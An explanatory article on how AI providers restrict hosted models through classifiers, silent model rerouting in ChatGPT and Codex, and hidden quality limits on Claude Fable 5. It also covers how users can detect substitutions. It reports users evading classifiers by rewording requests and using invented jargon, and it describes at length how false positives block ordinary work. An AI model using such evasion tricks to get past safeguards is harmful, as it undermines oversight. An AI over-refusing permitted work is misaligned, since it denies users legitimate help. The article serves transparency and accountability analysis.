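# Safe deployment of powerful AI models and users' trust in the companies that provide them

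## How a hosted model is restricted and what its users must take on trust

Companies that develop the most capable AI models usually keep the models and sell access to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, run their models on their own servers or a partner's, and users send requests over the internet. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Its users never receive the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so they cannot run or alter it themselves.

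A provider that hosts a model can add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using the model for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards include separate programs that check users' messages and the model's replies, and rules about who may hold an account. Users see only their own messages and the replies, so they know what happens in between mostly from the provider's own description.

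### The path of a request

A security engineer might upload a compiled program to Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, and ask it to look for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The restrictions an engineer faces depend partly on the engineer's account. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages cover identity verification and age checks. Anthropic also considers what it calls account trust signals when it tunes its safeguards, but it doesn't list the signals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. It doesn't mention notifying the account holders. Two customers can therefore send the same request and get different answers without either of them knowing it.

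The request next goes to a classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests or answers in a restricted category. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to Opus 5.5 along with everything else the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, so text that the engineer never typed can set one off. Anthropic lists scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities as an example of work that its cyber classifiers may flag. If they do, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answers instead. The engineer sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the older model until the engineer switches back. Customers can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic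 blocks some requests outright, with no fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

Developers who build products on Claude get different signals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Another model answers instead only if the developer has set up a fallback, and the response then names that model. The developer decides whether to tell the product's users about the switch.

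A classifier can also trigger a change to the answer instead of a block. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that a model reads before the conversation, when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. The user still gets an answer from the chosen model, but text that the user did not write has shaped it. Anthropic does not mention notifying the user in this case. A restriction that makes an answer worse without the user being told is a hidden limit. It is the hardest outcome to detect because the result looks like an ordinary weak answer.

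If the request gets through, the model may still decline it. Companies train their models to refuse some kinds of help, and the user then sees a refusal in the model's own words or an answer to a safer part of the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model on its abilities, risks and safeguards, says that OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. A developer who uses Claude could easily confuse the two kinds of refusal. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that both arrive with the same marker and that only the category shows which classifier intervened.

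Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that an output classifier can check an answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. The user still pays for the part already written, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it let some customers use models without these output classifiers, after manually reviewing whether each organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Verified access is the term for looser restrictions given to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

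The last step comes after the model has answered, sometimes days later, when providers search their logs for patterns that no single request would show. In one method, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together. With its Claude Fable 5 model, the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days because, as it explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Many regulated businesses found this retention hard to accept, so Anthropic plans to let them store the logs in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review whatever the automated monitoring flags.

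Users notice this review only when it leads to a warning or a restriction. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke a developer's access to the model when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and requests then return an error code. The whole organisation may lose access unless it gives each end user a separate identifier, in which case OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anyone who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

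### Why the line is hard to draw

Much of the work that these systems flag is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives penetration testing as an example. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with the client's permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. A criminal needs the same steps but lacks the permission, which is recorded in a contract that the classifier has no access to and that anyone can claim to have signed.

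Toxicology has the same difficulty. A drug developer may ask which features of a molecule make it poisonous so that chemists can remove them, but a poisoner could use the same answer to cause harm. Anthropic has Opus 5.5 fall back to the weaker Claude Opus 5 on dual-use requests in toxicology, virology and molecular design, but lets Opus 5.5 answer everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means.

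A provider can miss misuse even if it understands each request perfectly, because the harm may lie in how requests are combined. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a user who combines individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and tools, into a harmful whole. The provider therefore has to guess at intent from partial evidence, and its classifiers can flag harmless requests (false positives) or miss harmful ones. Some providers deliberately accept more false positives to miss fewer harmful requests, by blocking a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless.

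That choice burdens users, sometimes financially. Anthropic charges customers for a biology request that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, but not for a cyber request blocked at the same point. It justifies the charge partly as a way to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and partly by the low number of false positives it has measured in biology, which customers cannot check.

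### Hosted and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Its developer can still train it to refuse some requests, but users can retrain it to comply and run it without classifiers or logging. The developer cannot cut off these users by closing an account, or recall the copies they have downloaded. But users who run the model themselves know which model is answering them, while users of a hosted model largely do not.

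Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied whether customers could detect a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself could reveal its family but seldom its size. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

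An auditor who holds the model's weights can detect substitution better. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies ran their own copy of the advertised model and scored how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the researchers corrected for this and then counted the answers that still looked out of place. With 200 requests, and a substitute writing one answer in ten, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model and wrote one answer in ten, the test never caught it, even with 400 requests.

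Both papers are about saving money, but the limit they expose also applies to safeguards against misuse. Outsiders do not hold the weights of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot make the comparison. A customer whose conversation is labelled "Opus 4.8" must take Anthropic's word that the label is accurate. Neither paper suggests that Anthropic mislabels its answers. Cai and colleagues point to secure hardware that could prove which model ran, though providers would have to adopt it.

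### Trust, trustworthiness and three kinds of claim

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a talk to a symposium on auditing, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, two things that public debate tends to blur. People give or withhold trust, and pollsters can measure it. Trustworthiness is whether the person or institution being trusted is honest, competent and reliable, and so warrants the trust. A chatbot's popularity is evidence that people trust it, but almost no evidence that it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is far harder to establish because, O'Neill argues, anyone who is untrustworthy has to hide the fact. A false claim fails if people can readily detect it. The goal should therefore be what O'Neill called, in the later talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than more trust across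 the board.

How well users of a hosted model can judge whether to trust a claim about it depends on the claim. They can check some claims themselves. If Anthropic promises a notice when a fallback occurs, a user can send a request that is likely to trigger a fallback and see whether the notice appears. Users can also check the switch that turns fallbacks off, the charge on their bill, and whether an appeal exists. These checks cover only the cases a user happens to see, so seeing a notice confirms that Anthropic shows notices but not that every restriction comes with one.

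Other claims need an outside tester with special access from the provider. The main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful requests, and an ordinary customer who looked for one might lose their account. Government institutes can look for them by agreement with the provider. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes such work with the American and British bodies that test AI models. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

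Users must still take on trust the claims that only the provider can currently check: how often its classifiers are wrong across all traffic, why it rated a particular account as risky, and whether it applies limits it has never disclosed. Publishing more helps only up to a point, because some details would help attackers. OpenAI says its public description of Astra's safeguards summarizes a fuller internal report and leaves out information of that kind. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust and that auditors need secure access to the confidential material. They define four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

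O'Neill sees two uses for systems of accountability such as audit: they penalise untrustworthy conduct, and they give people who are not experts some evidence to judge by. Put to a provider of AI models, that comes down to three questions about any safeguard or promise:

1. Can people outside the company observe it?
2. Can an outsider test it?
3. What does the company lose by breaking it?

Users can observe a fallback fairly well when a notice comes with it, but a hidden limit is designed to go unseen. Safeguards also need testing, because a visible one may still fail against the first competent attacker. A company that breaks a commitment may lose a customer, a contract or its reputation, or have to pay a fine. It may also lose almost nothing, as when it rewrites a voluntary commitment in its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Even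 a heavy penalty deters little if nobody outside the company could find out about the breach, so penalties usually work only when outsiders can observe or test what the company does.

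## Unannounced model switching in ChatGPT and Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a program called a router to automatically select which model answered each message. GPT-5 was a family of models, some fast and cheap, others slower and stronger. OpenAI described the router at launch, but many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. With the release, OpenAI also removed older models, including GPT-4o, from the menu.

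Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users had lost a working routine and suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o as they would a companion. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and said it had fixed faults in the router. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would display which model was in use. Platformer argued that AI companies should give users control over the model or, where they can't, at least tell them which one is answering.

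### The safety router in ChatGPT

The August router was meant to match each question with a suitable model. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would "soon" also send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It did not say whether it would notify users when ChatGPT switched models.

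Users found the switch on 27 September by reading the technical data that accompanies ChatGPT's answers. The next day, a user writing as Lex (2025) published the relevant fields in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. One field showed that an "autoswitcher" was enabled, and another listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not documented. According to The Decoder, other users identified a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to receive prompts that might involve something illegal.

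Lex examined 48 exchanges and concluded that the router reacted to affection and to questions about the chatbot's persona, even where there was no sign of distress. In one pair of prompts, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.)

The field names are good evidence that a switch took place, because they came from OpenAI's own system and the company confirmed the router within a day. They are weaker evidence of what triggered it, because the exchanges came from one user's tests and a DeepSeek model parsed the data. The two prompts were also sent at different moments, so earlier messages could have affected the result. Sending each version many times in fresh chats would be a better test. Lex also accused OpenAI of going beyond a policy limited to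 acute distress, but OpenAI had given distress only as an example.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". That category is much broader than the example OpenAI had given at the start of the month. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

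A user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The router chose a model for each message, so the model that answered the question might not be the one that wrote the suspicious reply. Some users saw signs of a switch without asking. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user described answers labeled "GPT-5 used" in a conversation set to GPT-4o, and couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

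OpenAI kept the router but changed the model it used. In October, it began sending sensitive parts of conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster, and repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025).

### OpenAI's evidence for rerouting people in distress

Later that month the company published figures that help explain the policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. Platformer had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August, and 0.15 per cent of that is about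 a million people.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations to compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaining customers had chosen. GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance, and 39 per cent fewer on other mental health problems. The clinicians agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time, so the exact percentages depend partly on who judged the responses.

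The clinicians' comparison is reasonable evidence for moving someone in a crisis away from GPT-4o. It doesn't show how well the September router worked, because it used a version of GPT-5 from October. In OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, that version met the company's standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous one. The clinicians' comparison also didn't measure what happened to people whose ordinary messages the router sent to another model by mistake.

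Such mistakes are hard to avoid when a detector is looking for something rare. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing its detection to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest (both rates are invented for illustration) would flag 45 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The person in any one rerouted conversation would probably not be suicidal, even though the detector was working as intended.

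Users' complaints fit that pattern. When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, the session drew more than 1,200 comments, most sharply critical, according to The Decoder. People who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 reported getting answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" after they complained about work or described violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game. Some asked for a setting to let paying customers turn off the router. Reddit attracts unusually engaged users, so the session can't show how ChatGPT users in general felt. BusinessGhana reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* that many experts and users had welcomed the new safety features.

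### Rerouting in Codex

The second episode involved cybersecurity risks in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published that day, said that it would use classifiers to detect suspicious activity and that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". It did not mention that a different model might answer their requests.

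*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes how, a week later, a Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the answers were coming from GPT-5.2. The subscriber wrote that the rerouting later returned, even after verification through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified-access scheme for security work.

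The rerouting itself was deliberate. OpenAI explains in its Codex documentation that its monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 because that model is less capable at cybersecurity. At first the checks often applied to whole accounts, so a flagged developer could lose access to the newer model for unrelated work too. The company said that in most cases it planned to check individual requests instead.

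It is less certain whether a bug made the problem worse in February. A commenter in usefulposter's Hacker News thread wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This account is second-hand, and OpenAI does not mention a bug in its documentation. OpenAI does acknowledge that its system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and says it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Readers cannot tell from that figure how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

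The rerouting began before Codex had notices about it. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user shared what reads as a message from OpenAI about plans to add notifications across Codex to make people aware of the rerouting. According to the documentation, a notice was then added to the latest test version of the command-line tool, with the other versions to follow "in the next few days". Until their version had the notice, users had to check the logs for rerouting.

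By late April, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), users were seeing a banner that warned of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses. The quoted wording does not mention a different model, though Codex also had a rerouting notice. Vaughan links to complaints from developers whom the system had flagged while they were tidying up a user interface or taking part in a machine-learning competition. These individual reports can't establish an error rate.

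*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes rules under which developers who used the same model through OpenAI's API, the interface for building other products, could get an error code instead of a substitute model. OpenAI could therefore restrict GPT-5.3-Codex without letting customers believe they were still using it.

### The notices for GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved away from automatically switching models when a cybersecurity or biology request is flagged. According to an OpenAI help page written before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the model the user chose now pauses while an automated check runs, and the user can decide whether to try a weaker one.

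| | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Codex, February 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged message | A stricter model | GPT-5.2 | The chosen model, if the answer passes the check |
| What the user is told | The model's name, if the user asks | Nothing in the product at first; later a rerouting notice | That the request needs "additional safety checks" |
| What the user can do | Nothing to stop the switch | Apply for Trusted Access or report an error | Wait, or retry with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna |

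If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". This message is more frustrating than a weaker answer but much harder to misunderstand. According to the help page, a notice does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a breach of its rules.

The notice still leaves out the cause. A check can result from the current request or from a run of earlier ones. Checks caused by earlier requests may apply to everything the user sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests that have nothing to do with security or biology. Once ChatGPT and Codex both use the new system, activity in Codex can also affect ChatGPT. Someone who sees the notice while asking for help with a spreadsheet can't know that last night's debugging may be the reason. Clicking thumbs-down sends feedback but doesn't lift the checks.

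OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but "this control" refers only to the retry option. The promise does not cover switches by the router OpenAI built for conversations involving distress, or switches the company may make for other reasons.

### Whether a provider should switch without notice

OpenAI has publicly explained why it switches models, and much of its reasoning is persuasive. It has given less justification for not telling users. A company can override a user's choice of model and still tell them it has done so, and the figures on GPT-4o support only the override.

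There are reasons not to tell users about a switch. A person who has just confided in a chatbot may feel judged and stop talking if a banner labels the conversation as sensitive. Lex objected that OpenAI was implicitly treating every rerouted user as a potential crisis case, and a badly worded notice would make that explicit. A model name would also mean little to many people. The Decoder pointed out that most ChatGPT users never explore the different models, and Altman had called the old model menu a "very confusing mess".

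The argument for silent switching in cases of cyber misuse is that a notice tells attackers which request set off the classifier, so they can reword it and try again. But silence didn't conceal much in Codex, where an ordinary subscriber noticed the change within hours and confirmed it from a log. A determined attacker would presumably look at least as hard, while people with no reason to look are the most likely to miss a silent switch.

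Paying customers said they had paid for a particular model. In the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a Plus subscriber complained of being unable to keep a chat on GPT-4o, "even though that's what I'm paying for". A customer quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". A commenter in usefulposter's thread described charging for a rerouted Codex request as "stealing", because the customer had not agreed to pay for the worse model.

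Lex argued that silent switching could support a claim of deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law. The argument has some force, since OpenAI let people pick a model by name and then supplied another. OpenAI could reply that it had announced the plan on 2 September. A court would have to decide how much that announcement matters, and Lex does not cite a ruling.

Professional users have a more practical objection. The company Origin argues that because a model's answers already vary, the model itself is one of the few things a user can hold fixed, and a router removes that control. A programmer who doesn't know about a switch may spend an afternoon rewriting good instructions when the results get worse. Vaughan warns companies with compliance duties that Codex sessions may run on a different model from the one they configured, and says their audit records should allow for this.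 Notifying users of a switch would solve most of these problems without weakening the safeguard, because the provider could still prevent the stronger model from answering.

OpenAI has since made model names less prominent in ChatGPT. A later menu offered Plus subscribers "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think*. This weakens the complaint that customers chose one named model and received another, but it also gives them less information for checking which model they are using.

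### How people react to refusals and explanations

Experiments on related questions give some idea of how users might respond to a notice. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses in which a chatbot handled potentially harmful requests in different ways. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the details someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's reason for asking had very little effect on participants' reactions.

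The results can't show whether people would still prefer the softer treatment once they knew that another model had replied instead of the one they had chosen and paid for. The participants judged only the responses in front of them, and none had experienced such a switch. This matters because a provider might cite the results in support of fallbacks, since a weaker model's answer also gives the user something.

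Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested more directly how explanations affect trust. Peers graded the essays of 103 students in an online course, and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students received one of three levels of explanation. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. When the explanation also included the underlying marks, that benefit disappeared.

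This suggests that a short explanation of why a switch happened could help a disappointed user, but a page of classifier scores might not. The comparison is loose, however, because the students knew they had received a grade, while a rerouted user may not know about the switch. A student also has no reason to game the explanation as an attacker would. An experiment on fallbacks would need to give a weaker model to one group with a notice and to a second group without one, tell the second group afterwards, and measure their trust in the provider before and after. It would also need to include false positives, because an explanation that reassures someone in distress may annoy someone who was joking.

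### How a user can detect a substitution

Users can most easily find evidence of a switch in the model name that the provider sends back with its data. For Codex, Vaughan recommends running a trivial request and printing the "model" field of the response. In ChatGPT, a user can export the account's data and compare the default model recorded for each message with the model to which the message was "resolved". The forum post *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* reports that the default was GPT-5.5 but every message had been resolved to GPT-5.4. The poster could not tell whether this was a fault or an experiment.

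Slow or unfamiliar answers are a reason to check the model name, but they are poor evidence of a switch by themselves, because a busy server can feel much the same as a switch to an older model. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether heavy demand was the cause.

Both of OpenAI's switches could be detected from model names, but only because OpenAI's systems recorded the model that actually answered. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, users alleged that a small GPT-5.5 model was answering under the label "5.6 Sol used". Those reports are unconfirmed, but if they are true, users could not have detected the switch from the label.

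Statistical tests avoid relying on the label by comparing the answers themselves. An investigator collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as a commercial service and a trusted copy of the advertised model, and asks whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts with a function, k, that scores how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are answers from the first source, and y and y′ from the second, then

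MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The result is close to zero when answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and it grows when the two sets differ. To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the investigator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculate the result each time, and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the real ones.

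The best version of the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across a range of altered models, with an average of only ten samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. This does not necessarily mean the providers were dishonest, since compressing a model to save money can also change its answers.

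Without a trusted copy of the model, ChatGPT users would have to compare new answers with ones they collected earlier, when they believed the right model was responding. A different result could mean that OpenAI had switched models, updated the same model or changed its instructions. Cai and colleagues warn about providers that recognise test questions, but tests can also mislead when the provider is honest. OpenAI's safety router switched models only for messages it classified as sensitive, so someone who tested it with arithmetic problems could get the selected model every time and wrongly conclude that no switching took place.

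The test prompts would therefore have to resemble the messages that trigger the safeguard. In ChatGPT that might mean sending emotional and neutral versions of the same request. In Codex it would mean sending security questions, and enough of them could lead OpenAI to restrict the account running the test. Even a successful test would only show that the answers had changed, not whether the provider had swapped the model or placed a hidden limit on the original one, as Anthropic did with some AI-development requests to Claude Fable 5.

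## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI-development requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It belongs to the company's Mythos class. Anthropic had given the first Mythos-class model only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. For the general release of Fable 5, Anthropic added new classifiers. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, listed three areas they covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Requests in these areas would go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

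The launch post left out a fourth restriction, which Anthropic described only in section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026), on page 13 of 319. The company had added "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests aimed at frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most capable language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well than it could, and would not notify the user. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves a long excerpt.

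Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and would lose little except its effectiveness at developing frontier models.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It introduced them with "such as", so there may have been others, and it did not explain how it would combine them.

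Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. A provider might add an instruction to keep the answer general, or remove a detail from the request. The user still sees the message as typed, but the model answers the modified version. Anthropic already added instructions this way when a classifier detected possible spam or malware.

Steering vectors act inside the model while it runs. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern that goes with some trait, researchers can run the model on texts that have the trait and texts that lack it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, v. The provider then adds it to the model's activations, h, at a chosen strength, α:

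h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes answers show more of the trait, and a negative α makes them show less. A provider could look for a vector associated with expert work on training software and subtract it from flagged requests. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the provider can steer some requests and not others.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the model. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, the provider freezes a large table of weights, W, and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

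W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 160,000, or 0.16 per cent as many. A provider could train such an add-on on mediocre answers about pretraining and load it only for flagged requests.

None of the three methods changes which model answers. Codex users had discovered OpenAI's rerouting by reading the model name in their logs, but users could not have detected Fable 5's limits that way, because the model name would still have been correct.

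Anthropic says early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, the version of the same model it offers to vetted partners. The company treated the failures as apparent distress and tracked them as a possible welfare concern. It says the limit it launched caused no more apparent distress than the unrestricted model showed.

### The backlash and the reversal

The passage began to circulate within hours. Jonathon Ready wrote in a blog post that he hadn't expected to read such a thing in a model card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from researchers who usually disagree with Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it greatly strengthened the argument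 that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows science.

Goldman recalls that some developers had already complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that they said made it worse.

Anthropic backed down on Wednesday 10 June, telling Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the apology Anthropic gave Wired for making "the wrong tradeoff" and a longer explanation from Anthropic's account for developers. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

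Under the new version, users of Claude's apps see which model answered, and developers using the API receive a refusal with a stated category. Neither the longer explanation nor the rewritten section 1.5 contains a new estimate of how much traffic the restriction affects. The old figure of 0.03 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the new version, because Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would flag more harmless requests.

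The reversal earned an "A+" from thezvi, who gave the accompanying explanation a B-minus for not admitting the error more fully. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the speed of the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

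### Anthropic's reasons for restricting AI development

Anthropic was worried that a model good at AI research could speed up other developers, some of whom might build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. The company had described this concern in a February 2026 risk report, and it said in the system card that it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But those terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them, and Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break them. According to thezvi, the company later clarified that it mainly had foreign adversaries in mind, against whom contract terms and account bans are almost useless.

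The same system card contains evidence suggesting that the danger is less immediate. After using Mythos 5 extensively in its own work, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. It also saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. As thezvi noted, these findings are in tension with restricting the model on the grounds that it accelerates AI research. They don't contradict the restriction outright, because a model that can't replace a scientist could still save a competitor several months. But Anthropic was acting on a smaller risk than full automation of AI research, and it had not published an estimate of how much help the limit would deny rivals.

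### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic argued for secrecy because attackers can probe visible safeguards by rewording a request until the notice disappears, and can use a program to try thousands of variants. To withstand this, the provider has to block likely rewordings too, which also blocks more harmless requests.

Without a notice that a safeguard has been applied, an attacker can't easily tell whether an attempt to get around it worked. The provider can therefore restrict a narrower set of requests, closer to the ones it is worried about. Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be "targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives.

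Some users claimed to be probing Fable 5's visible safeguards by rewording their requests. thezvi quoted one who said the model helped with interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, as long as the user kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve". Another had replaced terms such as "red-teaming" with invented jargon. They may well have been joking, as thezvi presumed, but a notice lets users experiment this way.

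A hidden limit could also be less disruptive for people flagged by mistake, because they would keep using a somewhat weakened Fable 5, which might still outperform Opus 4.8. Judging only by the answers people would receive, thezvi considered a hidden limit the most user-friendly option compatible with Anthropic's aims.

These benefits depend on the attacker being unable to measure an answer's quality. A laboratory that trains large models can run the code it receives and see how fast training goes. It may not know how well an unrestricted Fable 5 would have done, but it can tell when the advice isn't useful and look elsewhere. An individual researcher with one small computer is less able to run that test. The secrecy would therefore have worked best against the people Anthropic was least worried about, although it would still have made automated searches for jailbreaks harder.

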